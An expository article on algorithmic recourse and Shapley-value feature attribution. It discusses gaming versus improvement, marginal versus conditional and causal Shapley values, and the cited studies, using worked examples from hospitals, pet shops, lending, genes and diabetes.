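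In the first population, every feature is a cause, so gaming is impossible and can't explain the result. Causal recourse still improved only about half of the people, because it stops as soon as the predicted chance of a good outcome reaches 50%, and about half of the people with that prediction have one.

The retrained models in the table learned from the same data as the originals, which predates anyone acting on the advice. In the Covid population, 99% of the people who followed causal recourse were still accepted after such retraining, though none of them had improved. Retraining on data from people who have followed the advice is a much harder test.

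### When many people act on an effect

Of every 100 visitors whom the hospital refuses, 95 have Covid. If all 100 take cough suppressants, the model predicts that all of them are healthy, which is true of only five. Its accuracy for this group falls from 95% to 5%.

König and colleagues then retrained the model on a mixture of data from before and after. The new score was −4.8 + 4.1 × V + 3.3 × S. An unvaccinated visitor without symptoms scores −1.5, so the hospital refuses her. The suppressant now works only for refused visitors who were already vaccinated, about 13% of the total.

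Symptoms are good evidence of illness as long as illness produces them. Suppressing symptoms directly makes them unreliable evidence, but vaccination does not, because vaccinated people's symptoms still depend on whether they are ill.

But acting on causes is not always enough. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company hires programmers. People vary in a hidden trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, while a degree lowers the requirement to 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The company accepts people with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it refuses only those who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy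 of 0.55 or less.

Suppose they all get degrees. Those between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, or 18% of them (0.10 / 0.55). In the data they look exactly like the earlier graduates, of whom 55% are qualified. Once the new applications make up a fifth of the data, 43% of all graduates are qualified, and the retrained model rejects every graduate. The applicants acted on a cause, but the company had used an effect, GitHub activity, to select who needed to act. The researchers prove that advice to act only on causes stays valid if the hidden factors are redrawn before people reapply. It also stays valid if the features are as informative about those factors after the action as before, as in linear equations with added background factors.

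They also fitted equations to real college data, with first-year grades as the outcome, and retrained the model on data that was one third new. The acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% for people who had followed nearest-input or causal recourse advice, but didn't change for those who had followed improvement-focused advice. Here too, the researchers had made it easier to act on effects.

A lender that regularly retrains its model goes through this cycle many times. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* looks for a scoring rule that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people's responses to it. In simulations based on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, the more strongly people responded, the worse a model that ignored their responses did compared with one that allowed for them. On artificial loan data, repeated retraining never settled on a stable rule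 when responses were strong.

Limited places cause a separate problem. If many people raise their scores, the score needed for acceptance can rise even though the scoring model stays the same, as Jabbari points out in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026). Even people who have really improved may then be refused again.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

The hospital could change the model instead of the advice. If the model ignored symptoms and admitted everyone who was vaccinated, nobody would gain anything by taking a cough suppressant, but accuracy before anyone acted would fall from 95% to 91%. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules that people respond to in their own interest.

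Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing rules that lead to real improvement requires solving a problem of causal inference. They imagine a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if better programmers merely contribute more, and the company's records could look the same either way.

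For the proof, we assume that there is a procedure for designing good incentives. It receives data on some features and an outcome, along with how hard it is for people to change each feature. It returns a rule that improves the outcome on average, or reports that none exists. We then take two variables that we know to be directly linked, such as illness and symptoms, and pretend not to know which causes which. We ask the procedure for a rule that reduces illness when people can change their symptoms effortlessly but can't change anything else.

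If symptoms caused illness, some change in symptoms would make people healthier, and a rule that rewarded exactly that change would improve health. If illness causes symptoms, no change in symptoms affects illness, and a procedure that looks for such a rule has to report failure. The result therefore shows which one causes the other. Repeating the procedure for every link in a causal diagram would give the direction of them all. Observational data alone generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure must also use some other causal knowledge.

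The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change in the cause would raise the average value of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a broad class of models with added background factors. They also stress that designing good incentives is still possible under their theorem, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

The theorem also allows a good rule to use effects. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule that uses only an effect still produces improvement, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. Similarly, if cough suppressants cost more than vaccination, an unvaccinated hospital visitor's cheapest way to get rid of her symptoms would be to get vaccinated, even if the model used only symptoms.

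### Whether an applicant owes anyone an improvement

Not everyone accepts that recourse should require improvement. One definition collected in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) is "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". By that definition, the visitor with the suppressed cough has had recourse.

One argument for this view is that people need to be able to plan. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's philosophical argument that recourse protects people's ability to plan their lives by letting them take steps to reverse a bad decision. If an applicant spends a year doing what the bank told her and is refused again, the bank has broken a promise. The bank chose the rule, so if the rule measured the wrong thing, it seems unfair for her to suffer for the mistake.

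*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) argues that a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history should let defendants change the prediction by clearing their criminal history. Otherwise, it would class some of them as future offenders solely because of their age. This argument doesn't depend on whether clearing a record makes anyone less likely to reoffend.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup reply that an institution makes a "binding commitment to misclassification" if it guarantees acceptance for actions that bring no improvement. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may put effort into something that the next version of the model ignores. The three authors do agree that an employer who has offered recourse should honour it, even if the applicants remain unqualified, and that gaming may be justified when a model's task is itself morally questionable.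 So both sides can agree that institutions should keep their promises but disagree about which promises to make. The answer plausibly depends on who is harmed by a wrong acceptance. At the hospital, that would be the patients, who had no part in the promise.

People the model has misclassified also shouldn't be asked to improve. Five of every 100 refused visitors don't have Covid and are coughing for some other reason. About nine in ten of them are already vaccinated, so advice to get vaccinated is useless to them, but a cough suppressant would get them the correct decision.

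Such people may prefer to contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which is meant to change a future decision, from contestation, which is meant to change a past one. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup imagine someone who can't enter an event because a model associates her country of origin with Covid. Advice about vaccination would hide why she was refused. The model counterfactual is that her predicted risk would have been lower if a different country had been entered. She can't change her country of origin, but the counterfactual gives her grounds for a complaint.

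## Credit for a feature the model never reads

Someone who contests a decision may want to know whether the model used a particular feature and how much that feature mattered. A popular tool for answering this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members.

### Dividing a prediction among the features

Let v(S) be what a group S would earn without the rest of the team. The members join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

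φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include member i, and n is the size of the team. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

For a model, the features are the members and the prediction is the earnings. The credits add up to the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction. But v(S) now has to be the model's prediction from only some of the features, and a model can't run on a half-empty form, so something has to go into the blank fields. There are two common choices:

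- The *marginal expectation*, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], keeps the person's own values for the features in S and fills in the other fields from people picked at random, whatever their values for S.
- The *conditional expectation*, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the predictions only over people who have the same values for S as she does.

The two agree when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues show how much they can differ otherwise, using a model that has two yes-or-no inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two features always have the same value, and each value occurs half the time. Their example is abstract, so suppose a pet shop uses the model to decide which customers get vouchers. The first feature is whether a customer buys dog food, and the second is whether she has a dog. The model outputs 1 (send a voucher) if she buys dog food, and never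 uses the second feature.

A customer who has a dog and buys dog food is the case (1, 1). The model predicts 1 for her and the average prediction is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the two features is 1/2.

| Known features | v, conditional | v, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Buys dog food | 1 | 1 |
| Has a dog | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Every customer with a dog buys dog food, so the conditional expectation is 1. The marginal expectation takes the dog food field from random customers, half of whom buy none, so the average output stays at 1/2.

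With conditional expectations, whichever feature is added first, dog food or the dog, raises the value from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1/4, although the model never uses the dog feature. With marginal expectations, dog food adds 1/2 in either order and the dog adds 0.

### Why marginal expectations describe the function

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal answer is the right one, and their argument relies on the separation between inputs and real features. To find out how much an input contributes to the output, we ask what would happen to the output if somebody set that input. Setting the dog field to 1 doesn't affect the dog food field, which keeps the distribution it has among all customers. In general,

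E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. (The equation is a simple case of Pearl's back-door formula.) The remaining inputs keep their usual correlations with each other and lose only their correlation with the inputs that somebody has set.

The only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter whether having a dog causes people to buy dog food, the reverse is true, or something else causes both.

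Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values for machine learning in 2017 with a software package called SHAP, defined them with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so the package approximated them with marginal expectations, which is accurate if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal expectations were the right quantity from the beginning, and that it was a mistake to try to improve on them by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

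They also ran tests with linear models, in which the marginal values came closer to the correct credits than the conditional values did. But they defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal expectations give for a linear model. A supporter of conditional values would not accept this standard, so the tests add little to the argument.

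*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal expectations, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one. Readers of a chart of Shapley values therefore have to find out which kind it shows.

### What "interventional" refers to

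Researchers often call marginal Shapley values "interventional", but the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the world. If our customer had not had a dog, she would not have bought dog food, and the model would not have sent her a voucher. The marginal value of 0 for the dog correctly describes the function, but having a dog still affects who gets vouchers.

Now suppose the model instead uses the dog field and ignores dog food. The marginal value for dog food is then 0. If the customer had stopped buying dog food and cooked for the dog herself, she would still have received her voucher, so the 0 happens to be right about the world too. In both versions of the model, the unused feature gets a marginal value of 0 and a conditional value of 1/4, but changing that feature in the world would change the decision only in the first version. Neither kind of Shapley value can distinguish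 these cases, because neither calculation includes which real feature affects which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds that information as a causal graph.

The name has also caused confusion about assumptions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the marginal version as an intervention in a causal graph where the features don't depend on each other. That independence would be necessary if the intervention were on the real features. An intervention on the model's inputs allows the real features to depend on each other in any way. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) correctly states that neither version assumes independence. Lundberg and Lee needed independence only to justify using one version as an estimate of the other.

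Conditional values are also easy to read as causal effects. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that for two features they equal the average of the values under two opposite causal assumptions. If having a dog causes people to buy dog food, the dog gets all of the 1/2, and if buying dog food causes people to have dogs, dog food gets it all. The average is 1/4 each, even though the second assumption is absurd. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally unsound. This is a good reason not to read the 1/4 as an effect. But somebody who learns that a customer has a dog should still raise their estimate of the model's output from 1/2 to 1, and this requires no causal assumption.

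### The dummy axiom

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from the theorem that Shapley's formula is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total, members who contribute equally must get equal credit, the credits for two games played together must be the sums of the credits for each, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. The last condition is the *dummy axiom*.

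Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, apply the dummy axiom to the model, so a feature should get no credit if changing its input never changes the output. Conditional values violate this axiom, as the pet shop example shows. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same violation in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data with ten features. The model used only three of them, but the conditional method credited the other seven.

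The theorem still holds because it is about v, not f. With conditional expectations, the dog raises v from 1/2 to 1 when it joins first, so it isn't a dummy member of the team. The theorem guarantees a unique division once someone has chosen v, but it doesn't help them choose. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker axiom, which requires zero credit for a feature only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it. The data distribution does depend on the dog, so this axiom would allow it some credit.

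Which axiom to adopt depends on what "irrelevant" means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings, including that the function never responds to the feature, that the feature is statistically independent of the outcome, and that it adds no information to the other features. Having a dog is irrelevant to the pet shop's function in the first sense. It is also irrelevant in the third, because once we know whether the customer buys dog food, having a dog tells us nothing more about the output. In the second sense it is relevant, because it predicts the output perfectly.

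The diabetes data also revealed a practical problem with conditional values, which require an average over patients who share certain measurements. Precise measurements rarely coincide. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, any one of them identifies him. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, so all ten end up with equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi could produce this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to the data. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the credits then depend on what counts as similar.

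### Customers who don't exist

To calculate the marginal value for the dog, we had to run the model on customers who have a dog but buy no dog food, and the data contain no such customers. This wasn't a problem because we knew the formula, but training only shapes a model's behaviour on cases like those in the data. All three functions below give the right output for every real customer.

| Function | Marginal credit: dog food, dog | Conditional credit: dog food, dog |
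|---|---|---|
| dog food | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| dog | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 10 × dog − 9 × dog food | −4.5, 5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The marginal credits in the last row describe the function correctly, even though they look absurd, because typing a 1 instead of a 0 into the dog field would raise the function's output by 10. This is useful to a programmer, since a single typing error could produce a wild prediction, but less useful to the customer who asks why she got a voucher.

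Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, see an advantage in conditional values being the same for any two models that agree on all realistic cases. They argue that computing marginal values involves evaluating a model on unrealistic cases, where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved".

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, made the same objection to a related method, which measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values among people and recording how much the predictions get worse. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In one simulation, five of ten features had equal effects on the outcome, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. With random forests (averages of many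 decision trees) and neural networks, shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three, and often more important than a feature with a larger effect, while with linear regression it ranked the features correctly.

A second simulation shows why. The outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. The random forest reproduced this where it had data, but elsewhere its predictions also varied with the irrelevant feature. Shuffling put data points in those empty regions, so the irrelevant feature's high importance score reflects how the forest behaves there. The score is misleading only as a claim about the outcome, or about how the forest treats realistic cases.

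An experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder for defenders of marginal values to dismiss. They created 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of a hidden switch set to 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five readings were centred on the wrong value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, and a good explanation of why it flagged one should give those five features the most credit. The marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often.

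The cause was the method of filling in blanks. Combining readings from two points often mixes zeros with ones, which makes a new outlier. This is a problem even for someone who cares only about the model. Each run on a mixed input gives a correct output, but the question was why the model flagged this point and not an ordinary one. The model would also flag many of the inputs used for comparison.

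### An attribute the model doesn't use

The first two functions in the table also show how a developer could hide the use of a sensitive feature. If regulators banned the shop from using dog ownership, the shop could switch from the second function to the first. Every customer would get the same decision, but the marginal credit for having a dog would fall from 1/2 to 0. The conditional credit would stay at 1/4.

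Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then continued the training with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over people, was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional values for sex.

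Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson from the same property. Suppose a fair model must not use a certain feature, and it doesn't. Conditional values may still give the feature credit, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. Both sides are right about the number but disagree about what the auditor wants to know. If a clerk could change the entry for sex without changing anyone's prediction, we should expect sex to have a marginal value of zero. A conditional value above zero shows that a person's sex carries information about her prediction. The auditor needs other evidence to tell whether that comes from a deliberate proxy, such as the neighbourhoods that banks once used to avoid lending to black applicants, or from a feature that has a good reason to be in the model and happens to be correlated with sex.

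### The case against Shapley values altogether

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two expectations a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. They cite an experiment in which models discriminated on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that SHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

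Conditional values require a separate model of how the features are related, and with d features there are 2ᵈ groups to consider. The values also depend on which features someone includes. If the pet shop deletes the unused dog field, dog food gets the whole 1/2. With the field it gets 1/4, and with a third field that always agrees with the other two it would get 1/6, although the decisions are the same each time. Two audits of one function could therefore reach different conclusions about a protected attribute, depending on whether the auditors included a feature that duplicates it.

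The dilemma is less serious for someone with a definite question. Rozenfeld reports that Chen and colleagues would choose marginal values to explain a model and conditional values to explore the data. But the dilemma does mean that no single number can measure a feature's importance for every purpose, and people often use Shapley values as if one could. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

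Their other objections apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, a person with the values 1 and 10 gets a prediction of 10, and each feature gets a credit of 5. The equal split is defensible because replacing either value with its average would reduce the prediction to zero. But adding 1 to the first feature would raise the prediction by 10, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by only 1, so the credits don't show which change would help most.

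The credit can even mislead a person about which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2, the maximum, so her feature gets a credit of 2. She may wrongly conclude that a higher x would improve her score further. A Shapley value compares her prediction with the average and doesn't measure how it would change if her x changed. She can find that out simply by running the model again with a different input, such as x = 1.5, which gives 1.75.

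## Loan defaults and leukaemia genes: true to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues saw no good way to choose between marginal and conditional Shapley values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone who uses a model to learn about patients or genes.

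They work with linear models, such as f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. Suppose every feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a person's three values are all 1. If the features are independent, both methods give credits of 1, 2 and 3. Now suppose x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ. Learning x₂ first raises the expected value of x₃ to ρ, so x₂ adds 2 + 3ρ. Learning x₂ after x₃ adds 2 − 2ρ. The conditional credit for x₂ is the average of the two, 2 + ρ/2, and by the same reasoning x₃ gets 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both conditional credits approach 2.5, while the marginal credits stay at 2 and 3.

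### A risk of death predicted without body mass index

Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to data on 25,535 people from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, so the marginal value of body mass index was zero. When the researchers included body mass index as a feature in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other four features received less.

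They suggest that an auditor could use this property to check whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developer removed, though they admit that a simple correlation check could do the same. A patient can't learn from the credit whether losing weight would change her prediction. It probably would if the credit comes from the correlation with waist circumference, because her waist would shrink too, but it would not if the credit comes from a correlation with age.

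### Resetting a loan applicant's features

For the case where the model matters most, Chen and colleagues used records from LendingClub, a website for loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression to predict default from features such as age, the number of open bank accounts and the amount requested. For each applicant they ranked the features by Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages in the data. After each step they recorded the predicted log odds of default, which a logistic regression calculates by adding up weighted features. The log odds fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

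The test could hardly have come out differently. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, so resetting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly that amount. No order of resetting can lower an applicant's predicted risk faster than starting with the features that raise it most. Chen and colleagues point out this connection. The experiment illustrates what marginal values measure, and they are the right choice for anyone who wants to know which entries on the form moved the score.

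But Chen and colleagues also want applicants to learn from the explanation what they would have to change to get a loan, and the test can't show that. It changes each input while leaving the others alone, and some of the changes, such as a different age, are impossible. In the earlier salary example, adding a dollar to the salary input added one point, but a real raise of a dollar added 2.5 points because savings rose too. A marginal value includes only the one point, while a conditional value would include the savings, along with any part of them that comes from having rich parents, which a raise wouldn't affect.

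### Forty genes among a thousand

The third study concerns acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Biologists want to know which genes' activity determines whether a drug works, and the model is only a means of finding them. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients but simulated the drug response, so that they would know which genes determined it. The simulated response was the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus random noise.

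They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. A Lasso tends to keep only one or a few genes from a correlated group. The researchers ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values and counted how many of the 40 true genes appeared at each position. Ranking by conditional Shapley values found more of the true genes than ranking by marginal ones, and both beat a random order.

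An invented example with two genes shows why. Gene A determines the drug response and also switches on gene B, which has no effect on the response. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One patient has a value of 1 for each. Because B predicts the response almost as well as A, the Lasso might keep either.

| Gene the model uses | Marginal credit: A, B | Conditional credit: A, B |
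|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 |

If the Lasso kept the wrong gene, the marginal values drop A from the list, while the conditional values keep it near the top. If the Lasso kept the right gene, the marginal values are exactly right and the conditional values put a useless gene next to it. Conditional values therefore hedge against the Lasso's arbitrary choice, which may well suit a laboratory that will test the top genes anyway, since missing a gene can be worse than running an extra experiment. But B's credit of 0.45 is not evidence that B does anything. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* recommends conditional values for identifying which features carry information about the prediction, and contrasts this with the effect of intervening on them.

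The scoring also leaves out some genes that would interest a biologist. In a real cell, a gene that switches on one of the 40 would affect the drug response too, and might be a good target for treatment, but the experiment counts it as a mistake unless it is also one of the 40.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose additional penalty spreads weight across correlated genes. The Elastic Net's marginal values found more of the true genes than the Lasso's marginal values, and about as many as the Lasso's conditional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Conditional values therefore lose most of their advantage when the model already spreads weight across correlated genes. Both methods still give A and B similar credit, so a researcher has to know which gene switches on the other to tell them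 apart.

### Letting causes join first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, add such knowledge by restricting the order in which features join. An ordinary Shapley value averages over all orders, while theirs can use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X₁ affects X₂, the credits are

φ₁ = v({1}) − v(∅) and φ₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}),

where v is the conditional expectation. This gives up the axiom that features which contribute equally must get equal credit, but keeps the other three. It also works with partial knowledge, since features whose order nobody knows can still join in any order. For our two genes, A gets all the credit if the model uses A, and 0.9 of it if the model uses B.

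The researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. To compute asymmetric Shapley values, they added age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later features.

The reverse order helps answer a different question. In simulated college admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. When the department joined first, gender received no credit. In a second simulation, men also recommended other men for admission. Gender then received credit even when the department joined first, although the recommendations were not in the data.

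*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes asymmetric values for gene data. These values can change abruptly with the assumed order. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets an ordinary credit of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second makes the asymmetric credits jump to 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model stay the same.

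### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues use the same formula but intervene on the model's inputs, so the other inputs are unaffected. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, which also changes the features downstream, so a feature's credit has two parts. The *direct effect* is the change in the prediction when the feature's value enters the model and the other unknown features keep their distribution. The *indirect effect* is the further change when the intervention shifts that distribution. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

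Their example of a causal chain is season → temperature → bicycle rentals. To add some numbers, suppose a model predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree and ignores the season. A winter day and an autumn day are both 4 degrees colder than the yearly average, so the model predicts 400 fewer rentals than average for each. A typical winter day is 10 degrees below that average temperature, and a typical autumn day is 2 degrees above it.

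On the winter day, the season has no direct effect because the model doesn't use it. Adding the season first lowers the expected temperature by 10 degrees and therefore the prediction by 1,000, which is an indirect effect. Adding it second changes nothing because the temperature is already fixed. The season's causal credit is the average of the two, −500. The temperature has only direct effects. Adding it first changes the prediction by −400. Adding it second changes the prediction by +600, because the day is 6 degrees warmer than usual for winter. The temperature's causal credit is therefore +100.

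| Day | Marginal: season, temperature | Causal: season, temperature | Asymmetric: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0, −400 | −500, +100 | −1,000, +600 |
| Autumn | 0, −400 | +100, −500 | +200, −600 |

Heskes and colleagues compared two days in rental data from Washington, D.C., one in October and one in December, with predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 bicycles. Both days were about 13°C, which was cold for October and mild for December, but their marginal credits are the same. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal credits because people explain events by comparing them with what is normal, but leave it to future studies to check whether users agree.

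In this chain, conditional values would equal the causal ones. The two differ when the correlation comes from a common cause. Heskes and colleagues imagine a genetic predisposition that causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Suppose a model ignores weight and predicts 3 minutes less sleep for each point of apnoea severity. For a patient whose severity is 20 points above average, it predicts 60 minutes less sleep than average. Among people of her weight, the mean severity is 10 points above the overall average.

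If obesity causes apnoea, her weight gets an indirect effect of −30 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its causal credit is −15 minutes and apnoea's is −45. If both come from the common cause, changing her weight wouldn't change her apnoea, so her weight gets 0 in either order and apnoea gets the full −60. Conditional values give −15 and −45 in both cases, because the data are the same. Asymmetric values based on conditional expectations do no better with a common cause, since neither feature comes before the other.

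*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects to averaging over all orders because the average includes cases in which somebody sets the effect before its cause, which is not how the data arise. Heskes and colleagues concede that the asymmetric version may be better when there is a clear order in time.

Causal Shapley values still explain the prediction, not the outcome. If the leukaemia model uses gene B, they assign 0.45 to gene A and 0.55 to gene B, because setting B would change the prediction, even though it would not change how the patient responds to the drug. They also describe average effects of interventions, so they don't use one person's background factors.

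*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the required causal graph from data with the PC algorithm, which looks for patterns of independence between variables. This would fail for season and temperature alone, because two correlated variables show the same pattern whichever one is the cause.

### A large breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study how features relate to the outcome. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

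G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate.

Among patients with a reading of 130, however, the equation implies a 97% chance of diabetes after an intake of 30 but only a 0.2% chance after an intake of 90, because the large breakfast already accounts for the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a high carbohydrate intake negative credit, as though it protected against diabetes. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Comparing only cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes. The doctor should use this association for the diagnosis but should not read it as a benefit of eating a large breakfast.

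The remedy is to observe the feature under study and intervene on the others. The contribution of a feature Xⱼ when the features in S are known becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and the cc-Shapley value ("causal context") averages it with the usual Shapley weights. An intervention on glucose overwrites the reading, which then contains no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero credit. Carbohydrate intake has no causes in the example, so intervening on it gives the same result as observing it. The correction for breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and glucose gets the credit. Intervening on every feature would go too far. Glucose doesn't cause diabetes, so nothing would get any credit at all.

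Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero credit if the graph contains no open path of association between it and the outcome. They also simulated patients who had skipped breakfast, with blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index as the features. A high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but conditional values gave it negative credit, again because of colliders. The cc-Shapley values gave it positive credit. In 3,000 random linear models, they measured how the weight of one feature changed when they took a second feature into account. Where the second was mostly a collider, observing it often changed the weight a lot, while intervening on it left the weight almost unchanged. In real measurements of eight proteins, PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein. The conditional values made this association mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley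 values preserved it.

The protein result cannot be checked against an independent standard. Martin and Haufe judge it by how well it agrees with each protein's individual association, which they consider insufficient in general. The method also needs the causal graph, assumes no hidden confounders, and requires two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features.

A cc-Shapley value also does not identify causes. Glucose gets credit for diabetes although it is an effect of the disease, and lowering the reading would not cure anyone. In the gene example, suppose the drug response equals A plus noise. A then gets a credit of 1, and B, which has no effect on the response, still gets 0.45 because B on its own predicts it. The two credits add up to 1.45 although the prediction is only 1 above average, so they no longer divide the difference between the prediction and the average.

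### Whether an explanation needs a model of the world

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further and calls explainable AI "causality in disguise". He sorts explanations into six questions, two each about the data, the workings of the model and individual decisions. He then states as theorems that anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six correctly, and that anyone with a different causal model will get at least one wrong.

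The second theorem proves less than it seems to, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and he assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. He defends the theorems as describing an ideal, like the best possible classifier, that researchers can approximate without ever having it.

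Janzing and colleagues say that the only causal knowledge they need is that a model's inputs cause its output. This is compatible with Karimi's theorems, because knowledge needed to answer all six questions may not be needed to answer one of them. Karimi distinguishes a causal model of the world from a causal model of the predictor, and assigns questions about feature weights to the model of the predictor. The bank already has that model, since it is the program that scores the applications.

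The disagreement is about what people want from an explanation. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values ignore root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, which people would normally count as causes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that words like "reasons" and "decision factors" can lead users in fields such as healthcare to infer real-world causes. That is a good reason to say clearly what a number measures, but it doesn't make marginal values wrong about the model.

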